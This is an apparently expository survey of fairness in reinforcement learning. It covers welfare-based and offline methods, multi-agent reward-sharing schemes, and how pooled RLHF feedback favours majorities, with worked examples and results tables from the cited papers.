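Constraints and floors set limits, but a designer may prefer to maximise a welfare score that balances the groups throughout. Most learning algorithms cannot do this directly because they rely on the Bellman equation, which defines the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. The algorithm can ignore rewards already received because they add the same amount to every option. Ignoring them works for the total reward and any fixed-weight sum, but not for Nash welfare, max-min or generalised Gini welfare.

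*Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with two users and Gini weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The first user has already received 10 and the second nothing. One action would now give the first user 0 and the second 10, and the other would give them 5 each.

| | Welfare of future rewards | Final totals | Welfare of final totals |
|---|---|---|---|
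| Give 0 and 10 | 2 | 10 and 10 | 10 |
| Give 5 and 5 | 5 | 15 and 5 | 7 |

An algorithm that considers only what users will receive in the future gives each user 5, which seems fair but preserves the first user's lead. If the algorithm also counts what each user has already received, it chooses the action that makes their totals equal.

Fan and colleagues build this memory into an algorithm called Welfare Q-learning. For each state and action, it keeps an estimate of each user's future rewards. It adds these estimates to what the users have already received and picks the action with the highest welfare. Fan and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to stable values, but this does not guarantee that the resulting policy is the best possible.

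In two simulated environments, Welfare Q-learning achieved much higher Nash welfare than the best fixed weights. It also beat the best mixture of policies that each served one user and a version of itself that ignored past rewards when acting.

Choosing at random can also raise the welfare of the groups' expected returns, but it does not make any single run fairer.

*Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies* tests both ideas with neural networks. A basic version maximises Gini welfare from the current state, a second adds the rewards received so far to the state, and a third also chooses actions at random. Each network takes the welfare weights as an input, so users can change them without retraining. The tasks are managing sea otters and the abalone they eat, gathering three kinds of resource, and advertising seven products.

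All three versions had higher Gini welfare than earlier methods that learn sets of policies. In the conservation task, the version with memory did better than the basic version, and the random version did better still. In the resource task, the random version had the highest welfare because it gathered more in total, even though its results were less equal than those of the other two.

### Learning the weights from past records

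If the designer cares about expected returns, the policy can do without memory. Every expected return is a linear function of the occupancy measure, so a score such as the logarithm of Nash welfare has no local maximum below the global one, and standard methods can maximize it. The best policy also maximizes a weighted sum of the groups' expected returns for some fixed set of weights. For Nash welfare, each group's weight is 1 divided by its expected return under that policy.

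T2, for example, gives returns of 7 and 4, so the weights are 1/7 and 1/4. With these weights, T1 to T4 score 1.93, 2, 1.91 and 1.57, and an ordinary weighted sum selects T2. But the designer must already know the best policy's returns to calculate these weights.

FairDICE, a method published in 2025, learns the weights and the policy together. It works offline, which means that it uses records of past decisions and never experiments on anyone. Adema, Galliamov and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] FairDICE*, explain the method and tried to reproduce its results. For each recorded decision, FairDICE calculates

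e = Σ μᵢrᵢ + γν(s′) − ν(s),

where μᵢ is the weight on group i, rᵢ is the group's reward, and ν is an estimate of how valuable it is to be in a state. A positive e means that the decision turned out better than expected. The method turns e into a measure of how strongly to imitate that decision, and trains the policy accordingly. A setting called β controls how closely the policy must follow the records. A second setting, α, selects the welfare score from the alpha-fair family.

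Adema and colleagues confirmed most of the claims about FairDICE on small tasks with discrete actions, after the original team sent them its code. In a building with four rooms and three goals, FairDICE learned from random behaviour to reach all three goals about equally often. Higher values of α made the results more equal but somewhat lowered the total, and higher values of β kept the policy closer to the recorded behaviour.

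FairDICE's published results for tasks with continuous actions were wrong. A programming error gave every recorded action the same weight, so the software only copied past behaviour (behaviour cloning). The original team confirmed the error. Because of the error, β had no effect, which explains why FairDICE had seemed to work equally well for a wide range of β.

After Adema and colleagues corrected the code, FairDICE's performance depended heavily on β, and most values gave worse results than plain copying. With a well-chosen β, FairDICE roughly matched copying on most datasets and clearly beat it on one. They found no reliable way to predict which value would work. This is a serious weakness for an offline method, because the obvious way to choose β is to test policies trained with different values in the real environment, which offline learning is supposed to avoid.

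They also built a test with 100 simulated people, each belonging to up to three of five groups. At each step, a government distributes one unit of reward by choosing from seven options. Groups that have received more than average tend to see better options later, so early advantages grow. FairDICE approached the performance of a policy designed to be fair when the records came from random choices, but failed when they came from a government that always favoured the first group.

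The result was milder in the four-room task. When 80% of the recorded visits were to one goal, FairDICE corrected part of the imbalance. Its score on an equality index, where 1 means perfectly equal, peaked at 0.7 to 0.8, compared with about 0.9 when the records were balanced. Records from real services are more likely to resemble the biased data than the random data, because officials rarely decide at random. A designer would need to check whether past decisions included enough good outcomes for every group before relying on such a method.

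### Changing the rewards instead of the learner

All these methods assume that whoever trains the policy wants it to be fair. In *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics*, Rezaei-Shoshtari, Yurchyk and colleagues (2024) consider a learner that only maximises its reward, and change its observations and rewards so that it treats groups alike.

A bisimulation metric measures how differently two situations behave. For a policy π, the distance between a member of group i in state s and a member of group j in state t is

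d = |difference in expected reward| + γ × (distance between the distributions of their next states).

The definition is recursive because it also uses d to measure the distance between next states, so d accounts for everything that follows. The difference between the two people's expected returns can never exceed d, so if an algorithm can make d small, the expected returns must be close.

The algorithm, called Bisimulator, first collects data with the current policy. It then adds a group-dependent correction to the reward and adjusts it until the learner receives similar rewards for people at the same rank within their groups, such as each group's median applicant. It can also change what the learner observes. For instance, a bank might see a larger rise in a disadvantaged applicant's credit score after a repayment, although the applicant's real chance of repaying the next loan stays the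 same. An ordinary algorithm such as PPO then continues training the policy, and the cycle repeats.

Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues tested this in a simulated lending market with 10,000 decisions per run. The approval columns show how many of the applicants who would have repaid a loan received one, as a share. ELBERT-PO is an alternative method that limits the difference between groups during training.

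| Method | Bank's return | Gap in credit scores | Approval, advantaged | Approval, disadvantaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,869 | 3.02 | 95% | 42% |
| Lagrangian-PPO | 3,440 | 2.52 | 94% | 72% |
| ELBERT-PO | 3,636 | 2.28 | 100% | 98% |
| PPO with Bisimulator | 3,583 | 2.24 | 100% | 100% |
| PPO with Bisimulator, rewards only | 3,568 | 2.22 | 100% | 100% |

The bank's return was about 7% lower with Bisimulator than with ordinary PPO, and Bisimulator did about as well as ELBERT-PO. Correcting only the rewards worked as well as changing the observations too, so in this market a regulator would not need to alter the credit scores the bank sees. In a simulation of college admissions, Bisimulator raised the admission rate for disadvantaged applicants who would have succeeded from 22% to 100%, with almost no change in the college's return.

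These approval rates leave out loans to people who default. A bank that approved everyone would also score 100% for both groups, so the table cannot show whether loans harmed some borrowers.

Another limitation is that the theory bounds the difference between groups only for the corrected rewards. A correction could in principle make these equal while the real returns stayed far apart, so the case for the method depends on the simulations. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues add that nobody has yet proved that training converges when the metric and the policy depend on each other.

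### What each method needs

| Method | What the designer needs | Guarantee or best evidence | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity constraint, small problems (Satija and colleagues) | Group memberships and a starting policy with a known small gap | Very probably no violation during learning | Needs huge amounts of data; can level down |
| Parity constraint, neural networks (Satija and colleagues) | Group memberships, and ideally a fair starting policy | Stayed within the margin in robot simulations that began fairly | Can hold back the group that learns faster |
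| Parity on several tasks (Song and colleagues) | A starting policy that is fair on every task | Very probably no violation in small problems | Large violations remained with neural networks |
| Learner and regulator (Eaton and colleagues) | A good ordinary learner and a way to find the worst-off group | Every group close to its floor, averaged over the mixture | Individual policies can miss a floor |
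| Welfare Q-learning (Fan and colleagues) | A reward for each group and a record of past rewards | Estimates converge | May not find the best policy |
| FairDICE (Adema and colleagues) | Past records with a reward for each group | Balanced results in small simulations | Sensitive to its settings and to biased records |
| Bisimulator (Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues) | Group memberships and control over the learner's rewards | Equal approval of good applicants in simulations | Real returns may differ even if corrected rewards match |

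## Training many agents whose rewards differ by group

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, the return of agent i depends on everybody's policies:

Jᵢ = Jᵢ(π₁, π₂, …, πₙ).

Researchers call this setting a Markov game. Suppose an outer district and a neighbouring district each have an agent that controls traffic lights on their shared border. Each agent can give its own district's road a short or a long green phase. The table lists the outer district's return first.

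| | Inner district: short green | Inner district: long green |
|---|---|---|
| Outer district: short green | 6 and 5 | 3 and 7 |
| Outer district: long green | 8 and 2 | 4 and 3 |

Each district gains from a long green phase whatever the other district's agent does. Two agents that learn only from their own rewards therefore end up with 4 and 3, although both districts would be better off with 6 and 5. Neither agent controls the gap between the districts. If the outer district's agent alone switches to a short phase, the gap grows from 1 to 4. Each agent also has to learn while the other is changing, so an action that worked last week may fail this week.

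Agents that share a reward have no incentive to gain at each other's expense, but the shared reward does not determine who does which job, so one agent can end up with all the unpleasant ones.

Most work on fairness in this setting measures equality among individual agents. Of the seven methods described below, only Fair-PPO's experiments compared groups. A measure of individual equality can miss a gap between groups. Suppose five agents earn 9 each and five earn 11. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, is 0.1. It is the same whether the low earners are scattered across the population or make up one social group, in which case the other group earns 22% more. Exact equality among individuals would close every gap between groups, but learned policies rarely achieve it.

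### FEN and the average agent

An early general method came from Jiang and Lu (2019), in *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*. Their Fair-Efficient Network (FEN) gives each agent the reward

(ū / c) / (ε + |uᵢ/ū − 1|),

where uᵢ is the agent's average reward so far, ū is the average across all agents, c is the largest reward available in one step, and ε is a small constant, set to 0.1. The numerator rises when the agents as a whole do well. The denominator grows when this agent is either above or below average.

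For example, suppose four agents share a machine that pays 1 per step to whoever uses it. If they take equal turns, each averages 0.25 per step and gets a FEN reward of 0.25/0.1 = 2.5. If they take equal turns but leave the machine idle half the time, the reward falls to 1.25. If one agent uses the machine at every step, its FEN reward is 0.25/3.1 ≈ 0.08, and the others each get 0.25/1.1 ≈ 0.23.

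This reward was hard for a single network to learn from, because the right action depends on how well the other agents are doing. Jiang and Lu therefore gave each agent four sub-policies and a controller that picks one of them every 25 or 50 steps. One sub-policy is trained to maximise ordinary reward. The others learn varied behaviour, which in practice often means keeping out of other agents' way. The controller tends to choose the first sub-policy when the agent is doing worse than average and one of the others when it is doing better.

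They tested FEN on a small grid where four agents compete for one resource. The last two columns show the share of time that the least and most successful agents held the resource.

| What each agent maximises | Time in use | Coefficient of variation | Lowest share | Highest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own reward | 96% | 1.57 | 0 | 0.88 |
| The average reward | 84% | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.46 |
| The worst-off agent's reward | 47% | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
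| FEN reward, single network | 57% | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| FEN reward, with sub-policies | 90% | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

Training every agent to maximise the worst-off agent's reward helped that agent less than FEN did. Most actions by most agents don't change the lowest reward, so the agents get little information about what to do.

In a second game, ten agents of different sizes eat targets that make them larger and faster, so early advantages grow. When the agents were selfish, one ate over 200 targets while others ate almost none. With FEN, the agents ended up at similar sizes and ate more in total. In a third game, five agents each make a different part of one product, so surplus parts are useless and equality directly helps output. FEN agents completed 48 products, compared with at most 23 for the rival methods.

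Jiang and Lu prove that agents with optimal policies for this reward use the whole resource and share it equally. The proof assumes that an agent's reward depends only on how much of the resource it holds. Zimmer and colleagues object that FEN also assumes equal access to resources, and that a low coefficient of variation does not guarantee an efficient result.

### SOTO and a shared welfare score

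Zimmer and colleagues instead propose having every agent maximise the same welfare score, such as generalised Gini welfare. Their method, SOTO ("self-oriented team-oriented"), weights each user's gains by how much they would raise the score. With the Gini weights in their experiments (1/2 for the worst-off user, 1/4 for the next, and so on), a gain for the worst-off user counts twice as much as the same gain for the next.

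Each agent has two policies. The self-oriented policy learns to collect the agent's own reward. The team-oriented policy receives the self-oriented policy's recommendation and the neighbours' estimated returns, and learns to raise the welfare score. The agent nearly always follows the self-oriented policy early in training, but the probability of doing so falls steadily to zero by the halfway point. The idea is that an agent must know how to obtain something before it can learn when to share it. When Zimmer and colleagues replaced the self-oriented policy with an untrained one, results got worse.

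One test of SOTO used a simulated three-by-three grid of intersections. Each agent controlled the lights at one intersection and was penalized for waiting time there. Selfish agents caused more total waiting than lights on a fixed cycle. SOTO had the lowest waiting times. FEN made waits more equal than random lights did, but its training broke down and it had the longest total wait.

In the theory a user can be a group, but here the users were intersections. Low waits at every intersection don't guarantee fairness among drivers, since people from a distant district pass through more intersections. A city could define one reward for each district's drivers, but then several agents would affect the same user, a case Zimmer and colleagues leave for future work.

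### Pursuers who settle into roles

*Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies* (Grupen, Selman and Lee, 2022) shows how a shared goal can produce unequal roles. Three pursuers chase one evader. The team gets a reward of 50 for a capture and loses 0.1 for each step without one. The evader's speed is 1, and the pursuers' speed falls from 1.2 to 0.4 during training, so they increasingly need to cooperate.

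Pursuers rewarded only for their own captures never learned to cooperate, and their success rate fell quickly once they were no faster than the evader. Pursuers that shared the reward kept succeeding even at half the evader's speed, but two of them drove the evader towards the third, which made most of the captures. These roles emerged during learning, and nothing in the rules favoured the third pursuer.

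All three pursuers received the shared reward in training, so the inequality lies in who gets credit for the capture. If they were employees paid according to that credit, most of the pay would go to one of them, even though the other two helped earn it.

Grupen and colleagues then forced the policies to be symmetric by giving all three pursuers identical network parameters. If two pursuers swap places, they also swap actions, so neither can have a permanent role. The researchers prove that, under such policies, an agent's identity gives no information about its reward if the agents differ only in identity and their starting positions are interchangeable. In the simulation, captures became almost evenly spread among the pursuers.

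The symmetric team's success rate dropped sharply when the pursuers' speed fell below 0.9, because herding an evader requires teammates to act differently. A softer version lets the policies differ but penalises each pursuer for heading in a different direction from its teammates. With a moderate penalty, the team's outcomes were slightly less equal, but it maintained its success rate until the pursuers' speed fell below about 0.7. With the strongest penalty, it did worse than the fully symmetric team.

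Grupen and colleagues acknowledge that the fairness score also improves when the pursuers are so slow that none of them catches anything, since they then all fail equally.

Their definition allows the sensitive attribute to be membership of a minority, but their experiments used each agent's own identity. They also class maximum speed as a non-sensitive variable, because it affects how well an agent can do its job. If one group is slower than another, the proof no longer applies, and under this definition the difference in speed would not be unfair in itself. Fair-PPO makes the opposite judgement, treating slowness as a disability.

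### A penalty on past and predicted gaps

La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, divide the agents, or the people they serve, into those with a sensitive attribute and those without. Their method, Fair-PPO, keeps the usual PPO objective and subtracts

λ × (a × |difference in past reward| + b × |difference in predicted reward|).

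The first difference is between the two groups' average total reward in the last episode. The second is between the groups' average future reward, as predicted by the agents' value networks from the current state. The weights a and b each range from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, which gives 25 combinations. λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. With both weights at zero, the method is ordinary PPO.

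Suppose slow agents collected 40 in the last game and fast agents 60, and the networks now predict 30 for slow agents and 35 for fast ones. With a = b = 0.5, the bracket equals 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 5 = 12.5 before the method's rescaling. The past gap comes from actual results, but one game may be unrepresentative. The predicted gap can reveal a problem before it occurs, though it will be too small if the network overestimates the slow agents' future rewards.

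The version above penalises departures from return parity. La Malfa and colleagues also built penalties for departures from two other standards: parity among agents with the same value of a legitimate factor, and counterfactual fairness. The agents learn separately, but calculating the penalty requires collecting every agent's group membership and reward.

### The berry game

In the first test, agents move around a grid, plant bushes, ripen berries and eat them. Some prefer red berries and others blue. An agent can change a bush's colour or get in a rival's way, and each colour spreads faster when more bushes already have it. The sensitive attribute is slowness: within each colour group, half the agents can move every turn and half only every second turn. La Malfa and colleagues trained group-conditioned policies, one for slow agents and one for fast agents.

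Many combinations of weights produced smaller gaps than ordinary PPO. Agents in the most equal policy the researchers examined spent much of their time ripening bushes, which helps others, while those in the least equal spent more time eating. SOTO achieved a similar balance of fairness and reward. FEN had the smallest gap, but its agents ate berries until none were left and ended up with the lowest rewards and the most unequal distribution among individuals.

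A small gap between groups can therefore coincide with poor results for everyone. An earlier version of the work, under the same title (La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), reports each group's results. These are the four settings with the smallest gaps under the return parity penalty, and the share of reward each group lost compared with ordinary PPO.

| Remaining gap | Slow agents' loss | Fast agents' loss | Weight on past gap | Weight on predicted gap |
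|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 53% | 56% | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.26 | 50% | 52% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.29 | 47% | 47% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.29 | 44% | 45% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The penalty was meant to help the slow agents, but they lost about half their reward. La Malfa and colleagues had expected only the fast agents to give up reward, and they describe the outcome as a comparable sacrifice by both groups. For the slow agents, this is worse than levelling down, which would have left their reward unchanged.

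Much of the gap also shrinks simply because both groups earn less. If both groups lose 47%, the absolute difference between them shrinks by 47%, but slow agents still earn the same fraction of what fast agents earn. Even in the first row, that fraction rose by only about 7%, since 0.47/0.44 ≈ 1.07. For example, if fast agents had started with 100 and slow agents with 60, they would have ended with 44 and about 28. The gap would have fallen from 40 to 16, even though slow agents lost more than half of their earnings.

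The gap sometimes shrank without lowering either group's rewards. One setting of the counterfactual penalty raised fast agents' rewards by 5% and slow agents' by 18%. It left a counterfactual gap of 0.41, compared with 0.25 for the setting with the smallest gap, which lowered the groups' rewards by 38% and 42%. A designer who looked only at the gap would choose the second setting, although both groups receive higher rewards under the first.

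The penalty compares fast agents with slow ones, so it doesn't address the conflict over colours. Suppose the agents that prefer red take over the field and earn 90 each, fast or slow, while those that prefer blue earn 10 each. Fast and slow agents both average 50, so the penalty on their average rewards is zero. Using colour as the legitimate factor doesn't help, because that version compares fast and slow agents that prefer the same colour, and they also earn the same. With either version, competition alone decides which colour preference wins. To protect both groups, a designer would have to compare the rewards of agents that prefer red with those of agents that prefer blue, or keep rewards above a minimum for each of the four combinations of speed and colour.

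### The hospital simulation

In the second test, HospitalSim, three learning agents run a hospital. The first sends each arriving patient to one of six wards, choosing between the right ward, which may be busy, and a backup ward that is faster but earns a smaller reward. The second assigns nurses and robots to escort patients who need help moving. The third moves spare doctors between wards. Three hundred patients arrive in each simulated twelve-hour day. Some have a physical impairment, so they move slowly and need escorts.

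The sensitive attribute belongs to the patients, not to the agents, so the penalty compares the rewards of impaired patients with those of other patients. This setup resembles a public service more than the berry game does, because the people affected don't control any of the policies. La Malfa and colleagues trained the agents for 2,000 simulated days and tested them on 500 more.

| Method | Patients treated a day | Gap between groups | Sent to the right ward | Sent to a backup ward | Sent to a wrong ward |
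|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 105.92 | 6.83 | 6% | 38% | 56% |
| Fair-PPO, a = 0.25, b = 0.25 | 105.74 | 6.98 | 6% | 45% | 49% |
| Fair-PPO, a = 0.25, b = 0.5 | 105.84 | 6.62 | 6% | 37% | 57% |
| Fair-PPO, a = 0.5, b = 0.25 | 68.69 | 5.31 | 4% | 44% | 52% |
| FEN | 223.17 | 11.76 | 20% | 18% | 62% |
| SOTO | 240.03 | 9.10 | 28% | 21% | 51% |

Compared with PPO, the Fair-PPO policy with the smallest gap reduced the gap by 22% but treated 35% fewer patients. SOTO treated three and a half times as many patients as that Fair-PPO policy, but had a larger gap.

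The main results give only the gap between the two groups' averages, so they don't show which policy is better for impaired patients. A gap of 9.10 could mean that impaired patients average 20.9 and others 30, or that impaired patients average 2.9 and others 12.

The number of patients treated gives a partial answer. SOTO leaves about 60 of the 300 patients untreated, so at most about 60 impaired patients miss treatment. The fairest Fair-PPO policy treats only 69 patients in total. So if more than about 129 of the 300 arrivals are impaired, SOTO must treat more of them than Fair-PPO does, however unfairly it chooses. With fewer impaired arrivals, the answer depends on whom each policy leaves out. A hospital would want the treatment rate and average reward for each group before choosing.

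There is also reason to doubt that the penalty caused the differences among the PPO policies. Ordinary PPO, which has no fairness penalty, treated 105.92 patients a day in the first comparison but only 63.85 in a second, which measured gaps among patients of the same priority. FEN and SOTO each treated almost the same number in both. If PPO's output can vary this much without a penalty, the fall to 68.69 may have little to do with fairness.

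In that second comparison, the best Fair-PPO setting narrowed the gap among low-priority patients from 8.10 to 7.44. It hardly changed the gap among high-priority patients and slightly widened the one among medium-priority patients.

La Malfa and colleagues suggest that Fair-PPO helps by sending more patients to backup wards, which relieves overcrowding. The table offers little support for this explanation, since the policy that used backup wards most had a larger gap than PPO. Every method also sent about half the patients or more to a wrong ward, so none had learned to run the hospital well. La Malfa and colleagues warn against basing policy directly on the results.

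### Weighting agents by what they already have

More recent work mostly returns to fairness among individuals. Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, combine the alpha-fair family of welfare scores with a way of training agents that each have their own policy. To judge a joint action, their method calculates

Σ Aⱼ / (ν + Vⱼ)^α,

where Aⱼ is how much better the action is for agent j than its current expectation, Vⱼ is the agent's expected return from the start, and ν is a positive constant that prevents division by zero. The more an agent already expects to get, the less its further gains count. If one agent expects 2 and another 8, and ν is negligible, a gain for the first counts twice as much at α = 0.5, four times as much at α = 1 and eight times as much at α = 1.5.

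The agents update their policies one at a time, in random order. Each takes account of the changes that earlier agents have just made and moves only a limited distance from its old policy. For the exact version of the method, Xu and colleagues prove that the welfare score never falls from one round to the next and that the policies approach a Nash equilibrium, where no agent could raise the welfare score by changing its policy alone. Two agents may still be able to raise it by changing together. In the traffic-light example, short green phases for both districts maximise the total, but in a different game the agents could settle on a worse combination.

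The proof requires positive, bounded rewards and agents that can observe the whole state, which real agents can rarely do. The practical versions use neural networks and approximate the exact updates.

Xu and colleagues tested these versions on two standard dilemmas. In Harvest, where apples grow back only if the agents leave enough of them, agents trained with the new algorithms gathered slightly more apples than those trained with versions that maximised the total reward, and shared them more equally. In Cleanup, where apples grow only if an agent gives up eating time to clean a river, they gathered barely more apples, and an earlier algorithm with a similar aim but no such guarantee seemed to do better.

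Higher values of α generally made the results more equal, but training became unstable when α exceeded 1. The score then depends mostly on the weakest learner, and if that agent stops improving, the others receive erratic signals. Lowering α or taking smaller steps reduces the problem. All the comparisons were among individual agents.

### When an agent's interest conflicts with the average

*Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* changes how each agent learns from its rewards, rather than the rewards themselves. Its method, FCGrad, uses gradients. A gradient is the direction of change in a policy's parameters that increases some quantity fastest. Each agent calculates one gradient for its own return and one for the average return of all agents. If the two are broadly compatible, the agent follows a weighted mixture of them. If they conflict, it follows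 the gradient of whichever return is lower, after removing the part that would reduce the other return.

Suppose a policy has two parameters, the agent's own gradient is (2, 1) and the gradient for the average is (−1, 1). Their product, 2 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = −1, is negative, so they conflict. If the agent is earning less than average, it follows

(2, 1) + 0.5 × (−1, 1) = (1.5, 1.5).

A small step in this direction raises the agent's own return and, to a first approximation, leaves the average unchanged. An agent earning more than average instead raises the average without reducing its own return.

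The paper proves that small enough steps never reduce the updating agent's return or the average return, and that the gap between the two shrinks to zero if conflicts keep recurring for as long as a gap remains. It acknowledges that conflicts may not recur in practice. The proof also considers only one agent's update at a time. A step that protects that agent's return and the average can still lower another agent's return, so the guarantee is less certain to hold when all agents learn at once.

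The clearest test is a game with a green and a red agent, in which 15 out of 16 coins are green. An agent gains 1 for taking any coin, but the other agent loses 2 if the coin was its colour. If both take only their own colour, their returns total 1 per coin, of which the green agent gets 0.94 and the red agent 0.06. To equalise their returns, the red agent must take about 23% of the green coins, and each agent then gets 0.28 per coin. Equality lowers the total by 44%, but the red agent, unlike the slow agents in the berry game, gains a great deal, with a return 4.5 times as high as before.

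FCGrad brought the two agents to nearly identical returns, with a Gini index of 0.010, compared with 0.474 for training on the average return and 0.509 for training on individual returns. FCGrad also gave the worse-off agent a higher return than the other methods.

In versions of Cleanup and Harvest with four agents, two always started near the apples and two farther away. When the agents maximised the average return in Cleanup, one of them took most of the apples and another mainly cleaned. Agents trained with FCGrad earned about as much in total, and the Gini index fell from 0.558 to 0.223. In Harvest, a method that penalises envy and guilt had a slightly lower index than FCGrad (0.087 versus 0.093), but its agents earned much less.

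The agents' starting places divide them into two groups, much as neighbourhoods divide people. When the agents in Harvest were trained on the average return, both agents that started near the apples did better than both that started farther away, and FCGrad removed most of that difference. But FCGrad does not take groups into account, and two agents per group is a very small sample.

### Sharing the work

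When agents share a reward, as the pursuers did, a designer may care more about who does the work. Ekpo, Liur and colleagues (2025), in *AdaFair-MARL*, require the workloads w₁, …, wₙ to satisfy

(w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (n × (w₁² + … + wₙ²)) ≥ τ.

The left-hand side is Jain's fairness index. For three agents, it is 1 if they complete six tasks each, 0.86 if they complete nine, six and three, and 0.33, the minimum, if one agent does everything. During training, the algorithm adjusts the penalty for breaking the limit, as Lagrangian-PPO does, so the designer chooses the fairness level instead of guessing a penalty.

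They tested this on a simulated resuscitation by three agents with different skills. The team has to fetch a board, place it under the patient, compress the chest, fetch a breathing mask and give rescue breaths, in that order.

| Method | Success rate | Workload index |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness penalty | 83% | 0.33 |
| Fixed penalty of 30 | 90% | 0.47 |
| Adaptive, τ = 0.55 | 93% | 0.60 |
| Adaptive, τ = 0.65 | 90% | 0.64 |
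| Adaptive, τ = 0.75 | 90% | 0.67 |
| Adaptive, τ = 0.85 | 86% | 0.93 |

Without a penalty, one agent did essentially all the work that counted. Balancing the work did not lower the success rate. The strictest limit produced nearly equal workloads, though the penalty had reached its maximum in every run.

The intermediate results are less convincing. Ekpo and colleagues report that 99% of test episodes met the lower limit of 0.75, but the average index was 0.67. If 99% of episodes had scored at least 0.75, the average could not have been below about 0.74. At τ = 0.65, they report that every episode met the limit, although the average was 0.64. The satisfaction rates and averages cannot come from the same episodes, so the rates don't establish that the method enforces the chosen level.

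The index also counts completed tasks and ignores how hard they are. Fetching a mask counts as much as a set of chest compressions, and the same number of tasks may be much harder on a worker with a bad back.

### From agents to groups

A designer could adapt most of these methods by replacing each agent's return or workload with an average for its group. For SOTO and the alpha-fair method, this means defining one welfare entry per group. The weights then depend on the group's average, so a poor member of a rich group gets little priority. A group can also meet its target while a few of its members do all the cleaning.

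For FEN and FCGrad, the change weakens the signal each agent learns from. If an agent gives up 10 units of reward, its own return falls by 10, but the average of a group of 50 falls by only 0.2. Each agent then has little influence on the gap it is supposed to close, and its own score drops very little if it leaves the sacrifice to others. The experiments with these two methods used between two and ten agents, too few to show whether learning would still work with groups of 50.

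## Training one language model for groups that disagree

Most developers of language models train one model for everybody. They cannot write a formula for a good answer, so they learn a reward from people's choices between answers. A group's influence depends on how many of those choices its members make and on how the developers handle disagreements between groups.

### How pooled feedback favours a majority

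Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three steps. Developers first fine-tune a model on examples of good answers. Next they show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and use these choices to fit a reward model that scores answers. Finally they train the language model to get high scores, often with PPO, and subtract a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model.

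The reward model usually follows the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the probability that someone picks answer x over answer y is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x) − r(y)))),

where r is the score. The formula assumes that everyone shares the same scores and that disagreement is noise. Suppose 80% of users always prefer x and 20% always prefer y. The pooled data look as if they came from one person who picks x 80% of the time, so the gap r(x) − r(y) is ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39.

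The last step magnifies this gap. As Halpern and colleagues explain, the ideal result of training is to multiply the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/w), where w is the weight on the penalty, and then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. If the starting model gives x and y equally often and w is 0.1, the trained model gives x more often than y by a factor of

e^(10 × ln 4) = 4^10 = 1,048,576.

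A fifth of users prefer y, but the model gives it about once in a million answers. With w = 1, the model would give the other answer 4 times as often as y, matching the split among users. At w = 0.1, the model gives a 60% majority's preferred answer about 58 times as often as the other, and a 51% majority's about 1.5 times as often.

With more than two answers, the largest group doesn't always get its favourite. Halpern and colleagues show that pooled reward learning ranks answers by a version of the Borda count, the chance that a random person prefers the answer to a random alternative. Suppose 60% of users rank four answers x, z, a, y from best to worst, and 40% rank them y, z, a, x. Answer x wins 60% of its comparisons, but z wins two-thirds, because everyone prefers it to a. So z scores highest, and x would beat it only if the first group made up more than two-thirds of users.

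Many developers take a majority vote on each comparison before they fit the reward model. In this example, x then wins all three of its comparisons and comes first, so the vote rules out both the compromise and the minority's favourite.

### Finding the groups and helping the worst-off

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove that a group with distinctive preferences must lose something when developers use a single reward. They compare the group's score under a model trained only for that group with its score under the shared model. Other things being equal, the loss is at least proportional to

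ε × (1 − η),

where η is the group's share of the feedback, and ε measures how much further its preferences are from a comparison group's than any other group's are. They call this an impossibility result, because collecting more data does not remove the loss. The minimum loss also rises as the penalty weight falls, in line with the arithmetic above.

In this formula, a group's distinctiveness matters more than its size. If two groups are equally distinctive but one supplies 1% of the feedback and the other supplies half, the smaller group's minimum loss is less than twice the larger group's. But the formula gives only a lower bound, and a small group's actual loss can be far larger.

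MaxMin-RLHF uses several reward models instead of one. It doesn't need group labels, but the developer must choose the number of groups. The algorithm assigns each user to the reward model that best predicts that user's choices, refits each reward model to its own users, and repeats until the assignments settle. It then trains the language model by the max-min rule. At each step, it calculates every group's average score and improves the language model for the group with the lowest score.

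As with any use of the max-min rule, the developer must first decide where zero is on each group's reward scale, because people's choices do not reveal it.

In a small test, GPT-2 completed film reviews for two simulated groups. The majority, 80% of users, preferred positive reviews, and the minority preferred short ones. Training with a single reward produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced positive, short ones. The two preferences were compatible, however, so the test doesn't show what happens when helping one group hurts the other.

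Chakraborty and colleagues ran a larger test with Tulu2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, and used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different preferences. They first measured how often a single reward model correctly predicted each group's choices.

| Majority to minority in the training data | Correct for the majority | Correct for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 67% | 70% |
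| 2 to 1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6 to 1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10 to 1 | 72% | 42% |

At 10 to 1, the reward model was clearly less accurate for the minority than chance (50%), so training on it would tend to push the language model away from what the minority wanted.

GPT-4 then compared the trained models' answers with those of the original Tulu model, according to each group's preferences. With a single reward trained on 10-to-1 data, the model won 55% of comparisons for the majority and 45% for the minority. With MaxMin-RLHF, it won 57.5% for the majority and 60% for the minority. Results were similar for two other pairs of groups, with the minority's win rate about ten points higher under MaxMin-RLHF.

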